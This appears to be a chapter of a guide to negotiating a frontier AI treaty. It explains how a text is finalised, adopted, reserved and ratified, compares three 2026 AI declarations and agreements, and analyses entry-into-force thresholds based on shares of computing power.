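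## Closing the text and bringing it into force

Once delegations have a nearly complete text, they have to settle the remaining points, check the wording and adopt the treaty. Governments then have to sign and ratify it.

### Settling the last points

About two weeks before the deadline, a chair can stop taking comments on the whole draft and work from a list of open points, which nobody can add to after a set date. Suppose an AI treaty has 25 points left. Some have technical answers, such as how to count a training run split between data centres in two countries, and a small group with engineers can settle those in a day or two. Others are the same dispute in several articles, so the chair can merge them. That might leave six, which go to ministers because an ambassador rarely has the authority to trade money for inspections.

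No government wants to concede first at this stage, but the chair can ask each one conditional questions in private. The chair might ask one government, "If the others accept outside testing, could you accept a seven-day deadline for incident reports?", and ask another whether it could accept outside testing if the others accept the deadline. Each can say yes without conceding anything if the other says no.

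Delegations often leave the final clauses until last, including those on reservations, withdrawal and entry into force. These clauses determine who is bound and when, though they look like standard legal text. In the closing weeks of the nuclear test ban talks, negotiators settled the list of states that had to ratify the treaty, and it is still not in force because some of those states have not ratified it. The chair of the AI negotiations should open discussion of the final clauses by the halfway point, before any delegation can refuse to agree to the rest of the treaty unless it gets its way on them.

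Lawyers and translators then check that the defined terms, cross-references and language versions match. They aren't supposed to change the substance, but changing a single word can do so. In Paris in December 2015, the final draft of the climate agreement provided that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission cuts, where earlier drafts had used "should". The American delegation noticed shortly before the closing session. A binding duty might have needed the Senate's approval, which the Obama administration had no hope of getting. The secretariat read out the change back to "should" in a list of minor corrections, and the parties adopted the agreement.

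Lawyers reviewing a frontier AI treaty should search it for terms left over from earlier drafts. If one article still applied to any "AI system" when the others applied to a "covered model", its duties would extend to spam filters. The lawyers should also check the numbers, because file conversion can drop a superscript and turn 10^25 into 1025. The annex should therefore give each threshold in words as well as figures.

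### The chair's final question

When the text is ready, the chair asks whether the conference wishes to adopt it, waits, and brings down the gavel if nobody objects. The chair should already know the answer from private conversations, and also decides how long to wait. In Paris, the French president of the conference, Laurent Fabius, brought the gavel down within seconds. Nicaragua's delegate had wanted to speak first but got the floor only afterwards. Nicaragua complained, but joined the Paris Agreement two years later.

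If one state does object, the chair has several options.

| Response | When it is possible | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the meeting and ask what change would help | Always | Other delegations may reopen their own points |
| Offer a statement in the official record | The objection is about what a clause means | The clause gets weaker if many states do the same |
| Call a vote | The rules allow one | The losing state may not join |
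| Rule that there is consensus anyway | Nearly everyone else will back the ruling | The state may obstruct later meetings |
| Have the meeting "take note" of the text | No other route is open | The text isn't a decision of the conference |
| Take the text to another forum | Its supporters have a majority there | The objector will contest the treaty's legitimacy |

The Mexican president of the Cancún climate talks overruled Bolivia in 2010 with few repercussions. Two years later in Doha, the Qatari president declared a second round of commitments under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, adopted while Russia was trying to object. The following June, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine retaliated by refusing to adopt the agenda of one of the treaty's two standing committees until the committee discussed how decisions were made. The committee lost almost all of its two-week session.

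An overruled state can still refuse to ratify, so overruling it mainly risks losing its later cooperation. How much that matters depends on the state. An AI treaty could probably survive the resentment of a country that only imports models. But if the objector hosts the data centres that inspectors need to enter, the chair would be better off suspending the meeting and accepting a delay.

### Statements, reservations and ratification

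After adoption, delegations usually explain their positions for the record, which does not change the text. A state that wants to exclude or change a provision for itself can make a reservation when it signs or ratifies. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they would defeat its object and purpose. Other parties may object, but a party that stays silent for twelve months is normally treated as having accepted the reservation, much as under a silence procedure.

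Reservations could easily make a frontier AI treaty ineffective. A government might ratify it but reserve the right not to report incidents at "facilities designated for national security", then designate its largest data centres that way. The Paris climate agreement and the statute of the International Criminal Court forbid reservations altogether. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles but allows some to its annexes. That would be a poor model for AI, because the training threshold would be in an annex.

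Some governments try to avoid a ban on reservations by making a "declaration" that claims only to interpret a clause. Under the Vienna Convention, any statement that changes a state's obligations is a reservation, whatever it is called. A treaty can also provide for declarations. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires each party to declare how it will deal with private companies, and the EU did so when it ratified on 15 May 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database lists the EU's declaration as an "added reservation" (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*), although the convention allows reservations only on the division of powers within federal states. A frontier AI treaty could likewise let each party declare which agency will receive incident reports, and forbid all other declarations.

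Ratification is usually the slowest step. The EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024 and took twenty months to ratify it. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and Overheid.nl listed no ratification for either in the middle of this year. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, so the EU's doesn't count toward those three.

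Governments can shorten the wait by applying a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. They applied the GATT, the world's main trade agreement, provisionally for almost half a century. In an AI agreement, provisional application would suit incident reporting, which mostly needs an office and a telephone line. It would suit a cap on training less well, because many parliaments would object to a government restricting companies under a treaty they hadn't approved.

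### Three AI texts that invited signatures

In 2026 governments produced three AI texts that needed nobody's consent except the signatories', so no state could block them.

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. It also calls on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and asks UN members to explore a new institution. The 22 leaders who signed at the start represented 20 countries, since two were from Finland and one was from the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026).

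All the national signatories to the call for global oversight of frontier AI models at its launch were heads of state, heads of government or foreign ministers. People in these posts can commit a state to a treaty without showing written authority, so only the call's wording keeps it from being binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the call specifies no capability thresholds and creates no testing regime. The call addresses its most concrete demands to companies, none of which signed.

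The Paris Call of 9 November filled that gap. French President Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty participants, most of them by video, after talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in June. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to disclose the known risks of their models, help qualified outsiders evaluate them and set up ways to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Both groups will publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in one public repository.

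Six states and ten companies signed at launch, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The German news agency dpa names the states in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan, probably because its prime minister attended the meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended too, but the United States didn't sign.

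Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* points out that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. The repository will be the easiest promise to check, and if it is still empty in a year, Martin-Bariteau will have been right.

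The third text is a treaty that 29 states signed in Shanghai on 16 July to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The Belarusian account, reported in Interfax's *Белоруссия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации*, adds training and a platform to match supply and demand in AI. None of these functions obliges a developer to test a model or report an incident.

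China proposed WAICO in July 2025, hosts its headquarters and keeps the treaty's official documents. It presumably also led the drafting, but how much the other founders changed isn't public. Kazakhstan opened the agreement to public comment until 15 July, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации*, and signed it the next day, so comments could hardly have affected the text. Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, and the total is now 38.

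China ratified on 6 November, 113 days after signing and before any other founder, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement by decree later that month. Klerk's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date on which both the agreement and the Russian decree took effect. The date probably applies only to the decree, because on 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry was still describing the organisation as being set up.

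| | Norwegian–Finnish call | Paris Call | Shanghai agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Finland and Norway | France | China |
| Way in for latecomers | Endorse the published text | Endorse the published text | Sign and ratify the finished treaty |
| Effect on governments | None in law | Voluntary promises | Membership, once in force |
| Effect on developers | Demands on companies that didn't sign | Voluntary promises by those that did | None known |
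| Signatories at launch | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | 6 states and 10 companies | 29 states |
| Latest count | 32 states and the Commission | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders, by Macron's count | 38 states |
| Missing at launch | United States, China, Britain, France | United States, China, Google, Meta | United States, Britain, Japan, every EU member |

The Shanghai agreement is the only one of the three that can bind a state, but it places the fewest demands on developers. The Paris Call has the most detailed promises about frontier models, but any signatory can drop them. Sponsors who want promises that are both binding and detailed will have to negotiate them, because a company may volunteer for testing that its government wouldn't make compulsory.

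The totals also overstate how many governments are involved. Five of the six states that launched the Paris Call, all except France, had already signed the Norwegian–Finnish one. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the Norwegian–Finnish call and are also among the Shanghai founders listed in 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ*. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution for AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. These three governments would make good sponsors for a UN mandate because neither camp could easily call them the other's proxy.

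### Conditions for entry into force

The Paris climate agreement could enter into force only after it had at least 55 parties that together accounted for at least 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions. This meant that neither a few large emitters nor many small ones could bring it into force by themselves.

When an agreement needs states with a certain percentage of emissions to join before it enters into force, one state can block it alone if its share is larger than the remaining percentage. The Paris Agreement required 55%, so a state would have needed more than 45% to block it. China had about 20% of emissions and the United States about 18%, so even together they couldn't have blocked the agreement, but without them, states with nearly 90% of the remaining emissions would have had to join. Both joined in September 2016, and the agreement entered into force that November, eleven months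 after adoption.

When the shares are less even, a single country can gain a veto, as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol. To enter into force, the protocol needed ratification by industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had 36% and Russia 17%. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the others could reach only about 47% without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the EU had agreed terms for Russian entry into the World Trade Organization.

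For a treaty on AI training, the natural measure is computing power, which is less evenly spread than emissions. Suppose the United States hosts 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and everyone else 10%. The American and Chinese shares are close to those Epoch AI, a research institute, found in 2025 in a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. That dataset covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, and companies have added a great deal since, so the table also shows two invented alternatives.

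| Shares of the United States, China and others | 55% condition | 80% condition | 90% condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 15%, 10% | United States can block | United States can block | Either can block |
| 70%, 10%, 20% | United States can block | United States can block | United States can block |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | United States can block | Either can block | Either can block |

With the 2025 shares, an 80% condition can't be met without the United States, because China and all other states together have only 25%. The United States and the other states have 85%, so they could meet it without China. A 90% condition requires both the United States and China. Together they have exactly 90%, so they could meet a condition of "at least 90%" by themselves, but "more than 90%" would require at least one other state.

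In the second row, China's share is five points lower and it loses its veto at 90%. Delegations would therefore fight over the figures and over which state each data centre counts for. An American company's data centre in Norway could count for Norway, where inspectors would have to go, or for the United States, whose government can give the company orders. If the treaty puts its duties on the state where training takes place, location is the better measure.

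The drafters also need to fix the shares when they adopt the text. For the climate agreement, the UN climate secretariat published a list of emissions used only to decide entry into force. Without a similar list, a government could build or reclassify data centres while others were ratifying, and the treaty might cross the threshold one month and fall below it the next.

### The willing or the two leading powers?

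A treaty that starts with willing states would enter into force after, say, twenty ratifications, whichever states they come from. The Norwegian–Finnish call alone has more than enough supporters for that. But if every country except the United States and China ratified a cap on training, the cap would cover about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, based on 2025 shares. Developers in the ratifying countries would also have good reason to move their largest training runs elsewhere. Governments could reasonably refuse such a cap until their main competitors accepted it, and a 90% condition would reassure them that those competitors would be bound too.

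Waiting also has a drawback, because it lets either power delay the treaty without losing anything itself. Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin digital rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects to the whole approach because a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carry on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws against hacking and hold developers liable. He is right that they needn't wait for a treaty, but enforcement by those two would still leave a country such as Kenya with no right to be told about an incident that affected it. A treaty among willing states could give it that right.

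It would be better to let different parts of the treaty take effect under different conditions. The articles on testing before release and on incidents could take effect after twenty ratifications. Willing states lose much less by going first on these than on training, since they can enforce a testing rule in their own markets. The articles on training would take effect only once states with 90% of computing power had ratified. If the United States and China stayed out, the other articles would still work, and officials would have tested the treaty's definitions on real incidents by the time either country reconsidered.

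The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, offers another solution. It was to take effect only after every state in the region and certain outside powers had ratified, but any state could waive those conditions for itself. It took effect in 1969 among the states that had waived them. Brazil and Chile ratified without the waiver and were not bound until 1994, and Cuba, the last to join, ratified in 2002. A similar waiver in an AI treaty would let a government accept the training rules early if it wanted to set an example, but few governments with large developers would use it.

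States can withdraw after they ratify. The United States has withdrawn from the Paris agreement twice, and the agreement stayed in force because the 55% condition applied only to its entry into force. A training cap would need a different rule, under which its limits lapse if withdrawals keep the parties below the required share for six months. Otherwise the remaining states would have to hold their own developers to the cap while most of the world's computing power was outside it.
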